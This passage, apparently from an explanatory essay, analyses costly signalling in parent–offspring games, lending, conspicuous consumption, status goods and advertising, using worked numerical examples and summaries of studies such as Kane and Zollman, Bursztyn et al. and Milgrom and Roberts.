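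The parent wants to feed a needy child if ka ≥ d, and to refuse a healthy one if d ≥ kb. In the example, 0.45 ≥ 0.3 ≥ 0.15, so both hold. The healthy child sees it differently. The food is worth b = 0.3 to it, and the parent's loss costs it only kd = 0.15, so it would like to be fed. A signal keeps it from asking if c + kd ≥ b, while a needy child still asks if a ≥ c + kd. Honest costly signalling is therefore stable if

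a ≥ c + kd ≥ b

In the example, c can be anything from 0.15 to 0.75. The signal costs both kinds of child the same, but a needy child gains more from the food.

Outcomes without any signal are also stable, and sometimes they are better for everyone. If 80 per cent of children are needy, the parent does best to feed every child without waiting for a signal. The average payoff is then 1.35 for the child and 1.20 for the parent, compared with 1.20 and 1.17 under honest signalling at the lowest possible cost. If 40 per cent are needy, a parent without information feeds no child, and honest signalling raises the child's payoff from 0.96 to 1.20 and the parent's from 1.23 to 1.26. Selection may not lead to honest signalling even where it is an improvement.

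To find out how often selection would produce honest signalling, Kane and Zollman drew 1,000 games at random, with each of the six parameters between 0 and 1, subject to the conditions for honest costly signalling. They started each game from 1,000 random populations. The children in these populations followed a mixture of four rules: signal when needy, signal when healthy, always signal, or never signal. The parents had four matching rules for giving. After 10,000 generations, extremely few starting populations had reached honest signalling in almost half of the games. More reached it where the signal cost was only slightly above the minimum that honesty requires. In earlier simulations by Huttegger and Zollman, populations were also more likely to end up without communication than with honest signals, and in some cases fewer than 20 per cent of starting populations reached honest signalling.

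These percentages are not probabilities for real species. The simulations may overestimate how often signalling evolves, because a random starting population already contains many children who signal and many parents who respond, whereas a species in which nobody yet signals starts close to the outcome without communication. They may also underestimate it, because parents might already respond to a cue such as size or restlessness.

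### A hybrid equilibrium in lending

Selection can also lead to partial honesty. In a hybrid equilibrium, some low types imitate high types and receivers respond only some of the time.

Suppose that 40 per cent of borrowers are good and that a loan is worth 10 to any borrower. The lender gains 1 on a good loan and loses 1 on a bad one. Without more information, it would lose an average of 0.2 per loan, so it refuses everyone. Borrowers can send a signal that costs good borrowers 1 and bad borrowers 3. This is one unit of the signal in the previous section, where honesty required 3.33 units. If lenders granted every request that came with a signal, all the bad borrowers would send it too, because the loan is worth more to them than the signal costs.

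Suppose that all the good borrowers and two thirds of the bad ones signal, and that lenders grant 30 per cent of signalled requests and no others. Out of 100 borrowers, 40 good and 40 bad ones signal. A lender expects to break even on each of these requests, so it has no reason to grant more or fewer. A bad borrower who signals expects 0.3 × 10 − 3 = 0, the same as from staying silent. A good borrower who signals expects 0.3 × 10 − 1 = 2, which is better than staying silent, so no lender or borrower can gain by changing strategy.

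The signal carries some information. A borrower who sends it has a 50 per cent chance of being good, up from 40 per cent without that information, and a borrower who does not send it is certainly bad.

| Outcome, per 100 borrowers | Spent on signals | Good loans | Bad loans | Gain per good borrower | Lender's gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No signals | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Hybrid, 1 unit | 160 | 12 | 12 | 2 | 0 |
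| Fully honest, 3.33 units | 133 | 40 | 0 | 6.67 | 40 |

Each good borrower spends less in the hybrid outcome than in the fully honest one, but total spending is higher because bad borrowers spend as well. Good borrowers still gain from spending, while bad borrowers only break even.

Each side's behaviour depends on the other side's payoffs. Lenders grant 30 per cent of requests because that is the bad borrower's cost of signalling divided by the value of the loan, 3/10. Two thirds of bad borrowers signal because lenders break even at that share. If the signal cost everyone a tenth as much, the same share of bad borrowers would send it, but lenders would grant only 3 per cent of requests. A signal that costs very little therefore produces nearly the same outcome as no signal.

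A market may circle around this equilibrium without settling on it. If lenders grant 40 per cent of requests, signalling is profitable for bad borrowers, so more of them do it. Lenders then lose money and grant fewer requests. Once they grant less than 30 per cent, bad borrowers begin to stop signalling, the signal becomes more reliable, and lenders grant more requests again. Wagner showed that in Spence's model such cycles continue forever under the replicator dynamics but die out under the best-response dynamic. Huttegger, Skyrms and colleagues, in *Some dynamics of signaling games*, report that a small rate of mutation also makes populations settle at the hybrid equilibrium.

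### Partial honesty against full honesty

Kane and Zollman compared the two kinds of signalling by giving the child both a lower-cost and a higher-cost signal. The higher-cost signal cost enough to support full honesty, while the lower-cost one could support only a hybrid equilibrium. They again drew 1,000 games, and let each population evolve for 50,000 generations because change near the hybrid equilibrium is slow. In the vast majority of games, the population was more likely to reach partial honesty with the lower-cost signal than full honesty with the higher-cost one. Full honesty was more likely only when both signals cost very little.

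Wagner ran a similar contest in Spence's model. He set the costlier signal at 1.025 units, barely above the minimum for honesty, and varied the less costly one. Partial honesty had the larger basin of attraction at every level he tried. The result is more credible because it appears in models of both begging and hiring, but both models allow only two types of sender and a few signals. Kane and Zollman note that little is known about hybrid equilibria when quality varies continuously, as it does in Grafen's model. Pawlowitsch, who works on these dynamics with Josef Hofbauer, calls them "relatively unexplored".

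Evidence from real senders is limited. *Condition-dependent trade-offs maintain honest signalling* describes a laboratory game by Rubin and colleagues in which people with conflicting interests developed partially informative communication. The control group had no conflict of interest, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of the signal's cost.

In the wild, partial honesty is easy to confuse with full honesty plus errors. In Quanta Magazine's *Hunger Game*, the biologist Hugh Drummond describes how blue-footed boobies sometimes ignore an intensely begging chick for up to 20 minutes and then feed it. The parents may be responding only some of the time, as the model predicts, or waiting until the food is digested enough to bring up. Lending records would allow a clearer test. In the hybrid equilibrium, lenders refuse some borrowers who signal, and those borrowers are just as good as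 the ones they accept. If the accepted borrowers are better, lenders must be using some other information.

### Agents that learned to give without a signal

In *Maynard Smith revisited*, Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi (2025) replaced evolving populations with two computer agents that learned the Sir Philip Sidney game through Q-learning, in which an agent estimates the value of each action and updates that estimate after every reward. The beneficiary could stay silent, send a weak signal at a cost of 0.25 or send a strong one at a cost of 0.75, and the donor could give or keep some water. Each agent's reward was its own chance of survival plus the other agent's chance multiplied by their relatedness. Each pair played 500 rounds, choosing at random for the first 50, and the researchers repeated every setting 1,000 times.

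In two of the three main settings, the donor's most common strategy was to give the water every time, whether or not the beneficiary signalled. In the third, the donor almost always kept it. Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi conclude that the game provides no incentive for honest signalling.

Their settings explain most of this. The table compares what the donor loses by giving with what it gains through its relative's survival.

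| Relatedness | Donor's loss from giving | Gain if partner is thirsty | Gain if partner is not thirsty | Donor's most common strategy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.40 | Always keep (97.1% of runs) |
| 0.8 | 0.10 | 0.80 | 0.72 | Always give (94.6%) |
| 0.9 | 0.05 | 0.90 | 0.225 | Always give (48.2%) |

In the first setting the donor never gains by giving, and in the other two the donor always does. None of the three meets the condition ka ≥ d ≥ kb, under which the donor would want to treat thirsty and comfortable partners differently. The experimenters also kept the beneficiary always thirsty or never thirsty, so the donor could learn nothing new from a signal. The study is good evidence that donors learn to ignore signals that could not improve their decisions, but it doesn't test whether costly signals would appear where donors need the information.

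In the second setting, the donor gives because it is so closely related to its partner that it values the partner's survival at 80 per cent of its own, a higher weight than a parent gives to a child's survival. If relatedness fell below 0.1 and nothing else changed, the donor would do better to keep the water whether or not its partner was thirsty.

The beneficiaries gained nothing by signalling, but they learned never to signal in only 46.1 per cent of runs in the second setting, compared with more than 80 per cent in each of the others. Many kept sending the weak signal to a donor that gave regardless. Learning can thus leave some useless signalling in place, at least for a while, when the sender's reward is large and the signal uses up only a small part of it.

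### What changes between strangers

Between strangers k is zero, so a donor that gives loses d and gets nothing back. It therefore keeps the resource whatever the other player signals. Huttegger and Zollman point this out, as do Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi. Receivers in a market respond to signals only because they profit directly, as the lender does from a good loan.

Honest signalling also requires a higher signal cost when the sender and receiver are unrelated. The condition for the sender becomes a ≥ c ≥ b, so in the example the lowest honest cost doubles from 0.15 to 0.3. A healthy child holds back partly because its parent's loss is also its own, but only the cost of the signal deters a stranger.

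Strangers can still do business without signals if the average sender is good enough. If 60 per cent of borrowers were good instead of 40, a lender could lend to everyone and gain an average of 0.2 per loan. Good borrowers would then get the full 10 without spending anything. An honest signal would raise the lender's profit from 20 to 60 per hundred borrowers but cut each good borrower's gain to 6.67, so good borrowers would oppose a signal that the lender wants.

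Costless signals can also work in small groups. Huttegger, Skyrms and colleagues describe a model with costless signals in which a receiver wants to match its action to the situation, but the sender always prefers one of the two actions. Honesty is not an equilibrium, yet with strong selection and rare mutations, a small population spent 57 per cent of its time communicating perfectly. The population moves easily from no communication to honesty because both players gain a lot from it. Deception then spreads more slowly because the sender gains little more by deceiving the receiver. Larger populations spend less time communicating honestly.

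Costly signals can evolve between strangers even when there is no hidden quality to reveal. Abolhasani, Moghimi-Araghi and Salahshour (2026), in *The Co-evolution of Costly Signaling and Cooperation in Social Dilemmas*, simulated 1,800 agents that met in random pairs. Each agent sent one of 100 signals, which cost up to 0.5, and then cooperated or defected depending on its partner's signal. In one version, a prisoner's dilemma, two cooperators received 3 each and two defectors received 1 each. If only one agent defected, it received 5 and its partner received 0.

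Some cooperation survived, but defection remained more common. Costly signals spread when they brought the sender enough cooperation to outweigh their cost, then lost their value as other agents exploited those who responded to them. How common a signal became depended more on this net return than on its cost alone.

Shared ancestry may still matter in this model. When Abolhasani and colleagues reduced it to equations that ignored the link between agents' inherited signals and their inherited responses, cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma collapsed. They also ran a stag hunt, a game in which an agent does best to cooperate if its partner does. Almost all agents came to cooperate in that game, and the population tended to settle on a narrow range of less costly signals.

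## Conspicuous consumption and status display

In *The Theory of the Leisure Class* (1899), the economist Thorstein Veblen argued that wealth brings esteem only when others have evidence of it. Spending on things of little practical use, which he called conspicuous consumption, is good evidence because it suggests that the buyer can do without the money. Darwin's theory of evolution influenced Veblen, according to *Charles Darwin and conspicuous consumption* (2021), and Veblen's argument closely resembles the one that Zahavi later made about the peacock's train.

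*Waste is good* (Prospect, 1999), an essay by an evolutionary psychologist, describes headphones that cost £9,652 but to most people sounded little better than a £25 pair. It argues that buyers of such products treat the price as a benefit because it keeps poorer people from owning them.

Zahavi's and Veblen's theories differ in what the receiver gains. A peahen that chooses a male for his train is supposed to gain good genes for her offspring. Veblen's displays convey social prestige, which *The Peacock Fallacy* (Mendoza Straffon, 2021) treats as a direct benefit to the displayer. Mendoza Straffon argues that Veblen's account explains human art better than Zahavi's does. Veblen's account also fits lending and trade, where receivers care about senders' money rather than their genes.

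### Why some buyers pay more than cost

A Veblen good is one that some buyers want more when its price is higher, because paying that price shows wealth or status. The existence of such goods is surprising, because a rich person who wants to display wealth could spend the same money on a better car sold at cost, and a rival manufacturer could copy an overpriced car and sell it for less.

In *Veblen Effects in a Theory of Conspicuous Consumption*, Bagwell and Bernheim (1996) worked out when buyers would pay more for a visible good than it costs to produce. They found that this ordinarily can't happen if preferences have the single-crossing property, which here means roughly that an extra unit of the good is always worth more money to a rich buyer than to a poor one.

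For example, a better engine might cost 100 to make and be worth 80 to a rich buyer and 40 to a poor one. Buying it at cost would leave the rich buyer 20 worse off and a poor imitator 60 worse off. A surcharge of 60 on the ordinary car would deter the poor buyer equally well, but cost the rich buyer 60 instead of 20. Rich buyers therefore choose the better engine, and a company that relies on a surcharge loses them to one that sells better cars at cost.

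The property can fail when more of the good becomes a nuisance. A fourth car takes up its owner's time, and rich people will usually pay more than poor people to save an hour. Suppose an extra unit costs £100, and the nuisance is equivalent to another £50 for the rich buyer and £20 for the poor one. The total cost is then £150 for the rich buyer and £120 for the poor one. A surcharge of £120 would deter the poor buyer as well as the extra unit does, and would save the rich buyer £30. The same surcharge can still separate the two buyers because a pound matters less to the rich one, who will give up more pounds for the same esteem.

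Bagwell and Bernheim describe an outcome in which budget brands sell at marginal cost, the cost of making one more unit. Luxury brands are of no higher quality but sell for more to people who want to advertise their wealth. Luxury makers earn a profit even under conditions in which competition would normally push the price down to cost. Rivals can't undercut them in the usual way, because a lower price would make the product a weaker sign of wealth.

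The price premium is a loss to the buyer but mostly not to society. Prospect contrasts a Porsche with a peacock's tail. The bird burns energy that nobody else receives, while the driver's money goes to the company's workers and shareholders. Only the additional steel, leather and labour in the car are used up. This makes no difference to the buyer's own growth, because the buyer can't reinvest the money in either case.

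### Paying for a platinum card

It is hard to tell from ordinary sales whether people buy luxury goods for status or because they like them. In *Status Goods*, Bursztyn, Ferman and colleagues (2017) separated the two motives by working with an Indonesian bank whose platinum credit card normally required an income of about 35,500 dollars a year. The bank phoned gold card customers and offered them all the platinum benefits, including the higher credit limit, for about 26 dollars a year on top of their current fee. Some were offered these benefits on a platinum card, and others on a card that looked like their old one.

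Customers offered the platinum card accepted 21.0 per cent of the time, compared with 13.7 per cent for those offered only the benefits. A second call that cut the price of the benefits by a quarter would have raised acceptance by an estimated 3.7 percentage points, about half as much as the platinum card did. Bursztyn and colleagues estimate that the average customer valued the card's status at about 15.50 dollars a year, though they call this figure only suggestive. The callers also praised the platinum card's elegant design and promised that everybody would notice it, so some of the difference in acceptance may reflect taste or salesmanship.

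Spending records suggest that customers wanted others to see the card. Bursztyn and colleagues compared the platinum customers who had the lowest credit limits with the gold customers who had the highest. Restaurants, bars and similar places accounted for about 17.5 per cent of the platinum customers' card transactions and 11.4 per cent of the gold customers'. Among platinum cardholders, 48 per cent were passing up discounts or cash back on another card they owned when they used the platinum card in a restaurant.

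None of this shows that the card benefited its owners. Some of the demand may come from people wanting to feel better about themselves. In a related online experiment, Bursztyn and colleagues asked some participants to write about an event that had made them proud, and they were then less keen on vouchers for luxury clothing. Spending for that reason is simply consumption unless receivers also respond to it.

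### Lenders and body weight

Better evidence that display can benefit the person displaying comes from *Worth Your Weight* (Macchi 2023), a study of how obesity affects access to credit in Kampala, Uganda. In poor countries obesity is more common among the rich, and people treat it as a sign of wealth. Macchi chose to study obesity rather than a car or a watch because a lender could take those as collateral, and so would have a reason to favour their owner that is unrelated to signalling.

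In one study, residents of Kampala rated thinner and fatter versions of 30 portraits, made with software. They rated the fatter versions 0.7 standard deviations wealthier, which made an obese person seem as wealthy as a normal-weight person who owned a car. Weight had no clear effect on their ratings of beauty, health or trustworthiness.

Macchi then asked 238 professional loan officers to judge hypothetical borrowers, each shown with a randomly chosen version of the portrait. The officers knew that the borrowers weren't real, but also that their choices would determine which real borrowers she later referred to them. About nine in ten either had performance pay or owned the business. When the officers saw the fatter portrait, they rated the borrower as more creditworthy and were 3 percentage points more likely to ask for a meeting.

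Macchi estimates that obesity helped a borrower as much as a 60 per cent rise in stated income. This comparison may exaggerate the benefit, because a 60 per cent rise in proven income would presumably have impressed loan officers more. Officers can't check a stated income on the spot, and they considered borrowers' financial information "not very reliable".

Obesity helped borrowers most when loan officers knew little else about them. When the profile also listed the borrower's occupation, collateral and earnings, the benefit fell by 50 to 70 per cent. This suggests that lenders were using weight in place of information they lacked, and that more direct information can replace much of the signal.

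Clerc, Gosselin-Pali and Wendling (2024), in *A Replication of Macchi (2023)*, reproduced the results from Macchi's data. This makes an error in the analysis less likely, but it doesn't test whether other loan officers would behave the same way.

Weight also depends on genes and early life, so it is at most partly a form of visible expenditure. The experiment is therefore more informative about receivers than about senders. Lenders with money at stake respond to visible signs of wealth, and easier credit is one way spending can raise an agent's return. The experiment did not address whether the heavier borrowers would have repaid more reliably.

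### Labels and turtle hunts

Nelissen and Meijers (2011), in *Social benefits of luxury brands as costly signals of wealth and status*, varied the labels on people's clothes in seven experiments and found that people wearing luxury brands were treated better and gained financially. In one experiment, volunteers collected money for the Dutch Heart Foundation. Those who wore Lacoste or Tommy Hilfiger shirts raised nearly twice as much as those in unlabelled shirts, according to Univers' *(Designers) clothes make the man*.

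Association with an expensive brand seems to matter more than the presence of a logo. Adweek's *Study*, a short report, says that viewers rated people in Lacoste and Hilfiger shirts as wealthier and higher in status than people in shirts with no label or the less prestigious Slazenger label. *Science endorses bling*, a blogger's summary, adds that people recommended a 9 per cent higher salary for a job applicant with a designer logo. On a salary of 30,000 pounds, that would be 2,700 pounds a year, many times the price of a shirt.

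Such a high return looks unlikely to last. Almost any applicant, rich or poor, would gain by buying a shirt that cost so little and brought so much, and employers would then have little reason to keep paying for it. The experimenters chose who wore which label, so the labels carried no information about the wearer's wealth, yet receivers still responded to them, as female widowbirds did to Andersson's false feathers. In the charity experiment, the additional donations went to the foundation and not to the collector, so they do not measure the collector's profit.

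Some displays use time and effort instead of money. *The benefits of costly signaling* (Smith, Bliege Bird and Bird, 2003) describes turtle hunting among the Meriam people of Torres Strait, Australia. Hunters pay for fuel, organise a crew and travel up to 20 kilometres to reefs where men jump from boats onto swimming turtles. When they hunt for a feast they keep no meat, and an average feast draws about 175 people. During the nesting season, islanders can collect turtles from the beach. When asked who was best at collecting, people replied that "everyone is good if they work hard", so collecting would make a poor signal of skill.

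Unusually, the study measures reproductive success, which is competitive fitness in the biological sense. Smith and colleagues used the number of living children that men of each age had to predict that a hunter would have 4.0 children over his lifetime and another man would have 1.7. Among men aged 30 or more, 20 per cent of hunters and 41 per cent of the others had no children. Hunters also had children with more women on average, and their partners had a better reputation for hard work or more children of their own.

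Healthy and energetic men might both hunt more and have more children even if nobody were impressed by the hunting. Smith and colleagues accept that they can't rule this out without an experiment. But they found no similar advantage for outstanding fishermen, dancers or political leaders, which makes general vigour a less convincing explanation, although the small population limits such comparisons. Even if the hunts attract partners, their cost may not be the reason, since a man who brings home a turtle would show the same skill if the fuel were free.

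### When display puts people off

A potential friend may not benefit directly from a person's wealth, as a lender does. In *The Status Signals Paradox*, Garcia, Weaver and Chen asked shoppers in a wealthy American suburb to imagine going to a wedding party where they hoped to make friends. Among those asked which car they would take, 65.6 per cent chose a luxury car over a basic one. Others imagined seeing a guest arrive in one of these cars and rated their interest in befriending that person from 1 to 7. Their ratings averaged 5.38 for the driver of the basic car and 3.83 for the driver of the luxury car.

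The same pattern appeared when students chose pictures for an online profile that they believed other students would see. Most chose a BMW over a Honda, but people who viewed the profiles were more interested in the Honda owner (3.46 against 3.01). This gap was much smaller than the one for the imagined wedding party, which suggests that the imagined party exaggerated the effect.

Garcia and colleagues also told 62 students that they would meet one of two people for a conversation, and asked them to choose which. For some students, one of the two owned a BMW and a Canada Goose coat. For others, the same person, with the same interests and home state, owned a Honda and a less prestigious coat. With the expensive items, 22.6 per cent of students chose to meet this person, compared with 48.4 per cent without them. Envy of the rich does not fully explain this preference, because a sample of people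 with household incomes above 100,000 dollars were also less willing to befriend someone with a luxury car, even though most chose to drive the BMW themselves.

*On the value of modesty* (2022) argues that modesty works better than status display whenever cooperation is the main goal. Emma Young, who reviewed the work for the British Psychological Society, explains that status signals can make people seem more self-interested. She adds that the evidence comes from Western settings and may not carry over to places such as Kampala.

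The same car can help its owner with a bank and hurt them with a future business partner. People can hide a platinum card when it would make a bad impression, but everyone can see a large house. If a sender depends on several kinds of receiver, the growth formula has to count losses as well as gains, and the return R can fall as spending rises.

Senders also seem to overestimate what they gain. Residents of Kampala thought obesity helped borrowers more than twice as much as it did, and most of Garcia's participants chose the car that made them less attractive as friends.

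### How rivalry cancels the gain

A designer shirt can raise an applicant's salary because the other applicants aren't wearing one. In the first section's growth formula, the return depended only on an agent's own spending, whereas a receiver who compares senders responds to the difference between them. An illustration with invented numbers shows what follows. Let an agent that spends a share c of its income on display grow at

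g = 0.10(1 − c)(1 + 1.25(c − m))

where m is the average share that its rivals spend. The last term raises the agent's return by 1.25 per cent for every percentage point by which it outspends its rivals, and lowers it by the same amount for every point by which it falls short.

If nobody spends anything, everyone grows at 10 per cent. One agent that starts to spend 10 per cent of its income raises its return to 11.25 per cent and grows at 0.9 × 11.25, or about 10.13 per cent. That is a small advantage, but rivals who grow more slowly lose ground, so they have a reason to spend too. Setting the derivative of g with respect to c to zero gives the best response to any level of rivals' spending:

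c = 0.10 + 0.5m

| Rivals' average share, m | Best response, c | Growth with best response | Growth when matching rivals | Growth when abstaining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 10% | 10.13% | 10.00% | 10.00% |
| 10% | 15% | 9.03% | 9.00% | 8.75% |
| 15% | 17.5% | 8.51% | 8.50% | 8.13% |
| 20% | 20% | 8.00% | 8.00% | 7.50% |

Each agent does best by spending slightly more on display than the others, until all of them spend 20 per cent of their returns. Because their spending is then equal, each earns the original 10 per cent return but reinvests only four fifths of it, and so grows at 8 per cent. If only one agent gives up display, its return falls by more than it saves, and it grows at 7.5 per cent. After 50 years it has about a fifth less than a rival that started with the same assets.

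Economists call the harm that one person's display does to others a positional externality. Bursztyn and colleagues tested for it in another experiment by offering platinum card holders a more expensive diamond card with the same functions. Twenty-two per cent of customers who heard only the offer accepted it, compared with 41 per cent of those who also heard that the bank had lowered the income requirement for the platinum card.

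The platinum card still worked as before, so these customers were apparently reacting to the loss of exclusivity. The experiment had only 93 participants, so the size of the effect is uncertain, and it measured demand for the card, not growth. But it does show a sender spending more because others have caught up, which is the step that drives the illustration.

Prospect describes how a whole society can adopt a costly signal. Japanese couples did not usually buy engagement rings until the diamond company De Beers ran an advertising campaign in the 1970s. After that, men had to spend at least two months' salary on a ring, and according to the essay, their marriages were probably no happier for it. A man who refused would have kept the money but might have seemed less committed than other suitors.

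### When selection favours display that slows growth

Selection depends on how fast agents grow relative to their rivals, so it can favour display even when all of them would grow faster without it. How much they spend on display depends on how strongly receivers respond, written here as b (1.25 in the illustration). Agents settle at spending a share 1 − 1/b of their income and grow at a rate of 0.10/b. If b is 2, they spend half their income and grow at 5 per cent. If b is 1 or less, the first percentage point of spending costs an agent at least as much as it brings in, so no agent spends on display.

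Better information can therefore have a large effect. A loan officer who can see a borrower's earnings pays less attention to the borrower's appearance. In the illustration, halving the response from 1.25 to 0.625 would end all spending on display and raise everyone's growth from 8 to 10 per cent. Macchi found a fall of at least half when loan officers saw financial details, but she studied a different kind of response, so her result can't be used to set b.

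Selection corrects mistakes about how well display works. An agent that thinks b is 2.5 when it is 1.25 would spend 40 per cent of its income while its rivals spend 20 per cent. It would grow at 7.5 per cent, no faster than the abstainer. If everyone made this mistake, they would all spend 60 per cent and grow at 4 per cent, and an agent with accurate beliefs could overtake them by spending 40 per cent and growing at 4.5 per cent. Competition would bring spending back down to 20 per cent but not below it.

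Agreements to spend less face the same difficulty. If all agents promised to limit display to 10 per cent, they would grow at 9 per cent instead of 8, but each could gain slightly by secretly spending 15 per cent. Either someone has to enforce the limit, or an abstainer needs receivers who don't compare displays. A separate market in which lenders looked only at accounts would let its members grow at 10 per cent, and they would eventually own more than the agents still outspending each other. Wasteful display is most likely to persist when all competitors depend on the same receivers and have no other way to convince them.

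In the illustration, display only moves a fixed set of benefits from one agent to another. Real signals may also help receivers make better choices, such as lending to borrowers who will use the money well. If these choices raised the average return above the first section's break-even point of 12.5 per cent, all the agents would grow faster with display than without it.

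## Advertising as proof of quality

Display can make receivers better off if it helps them choose well, and economists have studied this possibility most closely in advertising. Many advertisements contain almost no information about the product. A viewer who sees a film star drink a cola learns neither its price nor how it compares with its rivals. Most economists in the first half of the twentieth century regarded advertising as persuasion, which changes people's tastes and lets companies charge more for much the same goods, according to Bagwell's *The Economic Analysis of Advertising* (2003).

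### Nelson's argument

In papers published in 1970 and 1974, the economist Phillip Nelson argued that an advertisement with no information in it can still inform buyers by showing that the seller was willing to pay for it. He distinguished search goods, whose quality buyers can check before paying, from experience goods, such as restaurant meals, whose quality they can judge only afterwards. The seller of an experience good can claim anything. But a seller whose customers will come back earns more from each new customer than one whose customers won't, so it can afford to spend more to attract them. A buyer who sees an expensive campaign can therefore infer that the company must expect a lot of repeat business (Hertzendorf, 1996, *A Game Theory Model of Celebrity Endorsements*).

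Nelson gave two further reasons to trust advertised goods. First, efficient companies gain most from extra sales, so they have the most reason to advertise, and they can also offer the best value. Second, companies aim their advertisements at the people most likely to enjoy the product, so even an advertisement with no factual content is a hint that the product suits its audience.

Buyers don't need to understand this reasoning to benefit from it. If they buy what they have seen advertised, the companies that offer the best value still gain most from advertising, so buyers have good reason to keep the habit. This depends on good sellers gaining more from a new customer than bad ones do, which later economists showed is not always true.

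### The condition for separation

In 1986 Paul Milgrom and John Roberts turned Nelson's idea into a formal model. They defined quality as the chance that a customer likes the product, and assumed that only customers who like it ever buy it again.

Suppose a good product and a bad product each sell for 20 and cost 15 to make, and that a satisfied customer buys four more times.

| | Good product | Bad product |
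|---|---|---|
| Customers who like it | 90% | 20% |
| Profit on the first purchase | 5 | 5 |
| Expected profit on later purchases | 18 | 4 |
| Value of a new customer | 23 | 9 |

If people try only advertised products, a campaign that brings in 1,000 customers is worth 23,000 to the good seller and 9,000 to the bad one. Any campaign that costs between these amounts separates the sellers, because only the good one profits from running it. At a cost of 10,000, the good seller gains 13,000 and the bad one would lose 1,000. The campaign is burned money that costs both sellers the same, so it works only because the good seller gains more from being believed.

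A low introductory price could also prove quality. If the good seller charged the first 1,000 customers 10 instead of 20, it would give up the same 10,000, and a bad seller would still lose by copying it. The customers would keep the money, and the low price would attract more of them. Milgrom and Roberts let the seller choose both its price and its advertising. Bagwell shows that a good seller in their model advertises only if the good product costs more to make than the bad one. Otherwise it does best with a low price and no advertising.

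A higher introductory price loses sales. When quality is expensive to produce, those lost sales hurt a high-quality seller less today than a low-quality one, because it earns less on each sale. But they hurt it more later, because its customers would have come back. Where these two effects balance, changing the price no longer helps buyers tell the sellers apart, and any further signalling has to come from advertising. Burning money on advertising therefore makes sense as a signal in fewer markets than Nelson's argument suggests.

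Buyers also have to notice how much a company spends. Most people see only a few of a company's advertisements, and Hertzendorf explains celebrity endorsements as a way to solve this problem. Someone who sees one ordinary commercial can infer that the company has spent tens of thousands of dollars. If Elton John appears in it, the viewer can infer that the company has spent millions. Advertising during the Super Bowl, the American football final, works in a similar way. In 1995, a half-minute commercial cost about a million dollars, and roughly half of all Americans were watching.

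Gary Becker and Kevin Murphy objected in 1993 that if the amount spent on advertising signals quality, companies should publicise their advertising budgets, yet almost none do. *Does Competition Increase Advertising?* (Lai and Ng, 2023) quotes this objection.

### When bad products are more profitable

In 1978 Richard Schmalensee pointed out that bad products are often cheaper to make. Suppose the good product in the example costs 18 to make and the bad one 14, and both still sell for 20. The good seller now earns 2 on each sale, so a new customer is worth 2 + 0.9 × 4 × 2 = 9.2. The bad seller earns 6 on each sale, so a new customer is worth 6 + 0.2 × 4 × 6 = 10.8, even though most customers never return. The bad seller can therefore spend more than the good one to attract each customer. At these rates of repeat purchase, advertising can distinguish the good seller from the bad one only if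 the bad seller's profit per sale is less than about 2.6 times the good seller's.

In Schmalensee's model, the worst products can be the most heavily advertised. Bagwell notes a weakness in the model: buyers keep responding to advertising even though it leads them to bad products. If buyers learned from experience, they would stop responding, and such advertising would no longer be profitable. Schmalensee's objection therefore gives more support to the claim that advertising may carry no information than to the prediction that bad products will dominate it for long.

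In 1984, Richard Kihlstrom and Michael Riordan modelled advertising as an entrance fee to the market for high-quality goods, where sellers get a higher price, assuming that buyers draw correct conclusions from it. If each seller makes only one sale, the fee can keep out bad sellers only if good products are sufficiently cheaper to make. Suppose the high-quality price is 20 and the product costs a good seller 13 to make and a bad one 15. The good seller would pay up to 7 to enter and the bad one up to 5, so a fee of 6 keeps out only the bad one. It is unusual for good products to be cheaper to make, but Lai and Ng give the example of software companies that write the full version first and then pay to remove features for a student edition. Kihlstrom and Riordan found that when customers can come back to buy again, advertising can signal quality even if bad products are slightly cheaper to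 make.

Linnemer (2008), in *Dissipative Advertising Signals Quality even without Repeat Purchases*, reached a different result for a single sale by allowing production costs to vary among products of the same quality. A high price might then come from a good seller or from a bad one with high costs, so price alone can't prove quality and the good seller has to advertise as well. Buyers learn the product's quality, but the good seller spends so much on advertising that its profit equals that of the worst seller with the same production cost. In such a market, better products would not make a company grow any faster.

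### What a cheat would lose

So far, each seller has been stuck with a good or a bad product, but many sellers can choose quality each time. A restaurant with a fine reputation, for example, can quietly buy cheaper fish. *The Role of Market Forces in Assuring Contractual Performance* (Klein and Leffler, 1981) analyses a market in which no court enforces sellers' promises and buyers can only respond to cheating by taking their custom elsewhere. That threat has no force if the price just covers the cost of good quality, because the seller then has no future profit to lose. To deter cheating, the price has to include a premium worth more over time than the profit from cheating once.

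The formula is simple in the version by Rasmusen and Perri (2001), in *Can High Prices Ensure Product Quality*. If good quality costs H to make, bad quality costs L, and the interest rate between purchases is r, the lowest price that keeps the seller honest is

P = H + r(H − L)

If a good product costs 18 to make, a poor one costs 14, and the interest rate is 10 per cent, the price is 18.40. An honest seller earns 0.40 a year for ever, which is worth 4 today. A cheat earns 4.40 at the end of the first year and nothing afterwards, which is also worth 4. If customers return so rarely that interest between purchases comes to 50 per cent, the price has to be 20.

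A lasting profit should attract new companies, but they can't compete by charging less, because buyers would rightly expect a cheaper company to cheat. Klein and Leffler argued that companies instead compete by spending money on advertising and other conspicuous assets that they can't resell. In the example, a company could spend 4 on advertising when it enters the market and recover it from the premium over the following years. The prospect of losing that premium deters it from cheating, since the advertising money is gone whether it cheats or not.

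Rasmusen and Perri object that this doesn't explain why any company would spend the money. If buyers know everyone's costs, they can infer from the price alone that cheating is unprofitable, and companies already in the market can keep the profit. Spending has a purpose only when buyers can't tell which companies can make good products at a low cost. Suppose some companies would need 20 to make the good product but, like everyone else, can make the bad one for 14. At a price of 18.40 they would enter, cheat once for a profit of 4.40 and leave. The low-cost companies can deter them by first wasting enough money to cancel this profit. That amount is worth 4 today and uses up their entire future premium.

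This answers Schmalensee's worry about sellers who advertise, cheat and disappear, but only if those sellers can't make bad products more cheaply than able companies could. If the bad product costs the short-lived seller 15, able companies have to spend only about 3.1 on advertising, in today's money, and keep 0.9. If it costs the short-lived seller 13, a single round of cheating brings in 5.40, which is more than an honest company could afford to spend on advertising, so advertising no longer signals quality.

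Advertising that raises sales, and so isn't wasted, can also strengthen a company's incentive to be honest. Bagwell considers a company whose first campaign makes its sales grow each year for as long as it keeps its good name. Cheating would lose the company this growing business, so a lower price is enough to keep it honest. If sales grow by 5 per cent a year, the lowest such price in the example falls from 18.40 to about 18.19.

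### When the seller may fail first

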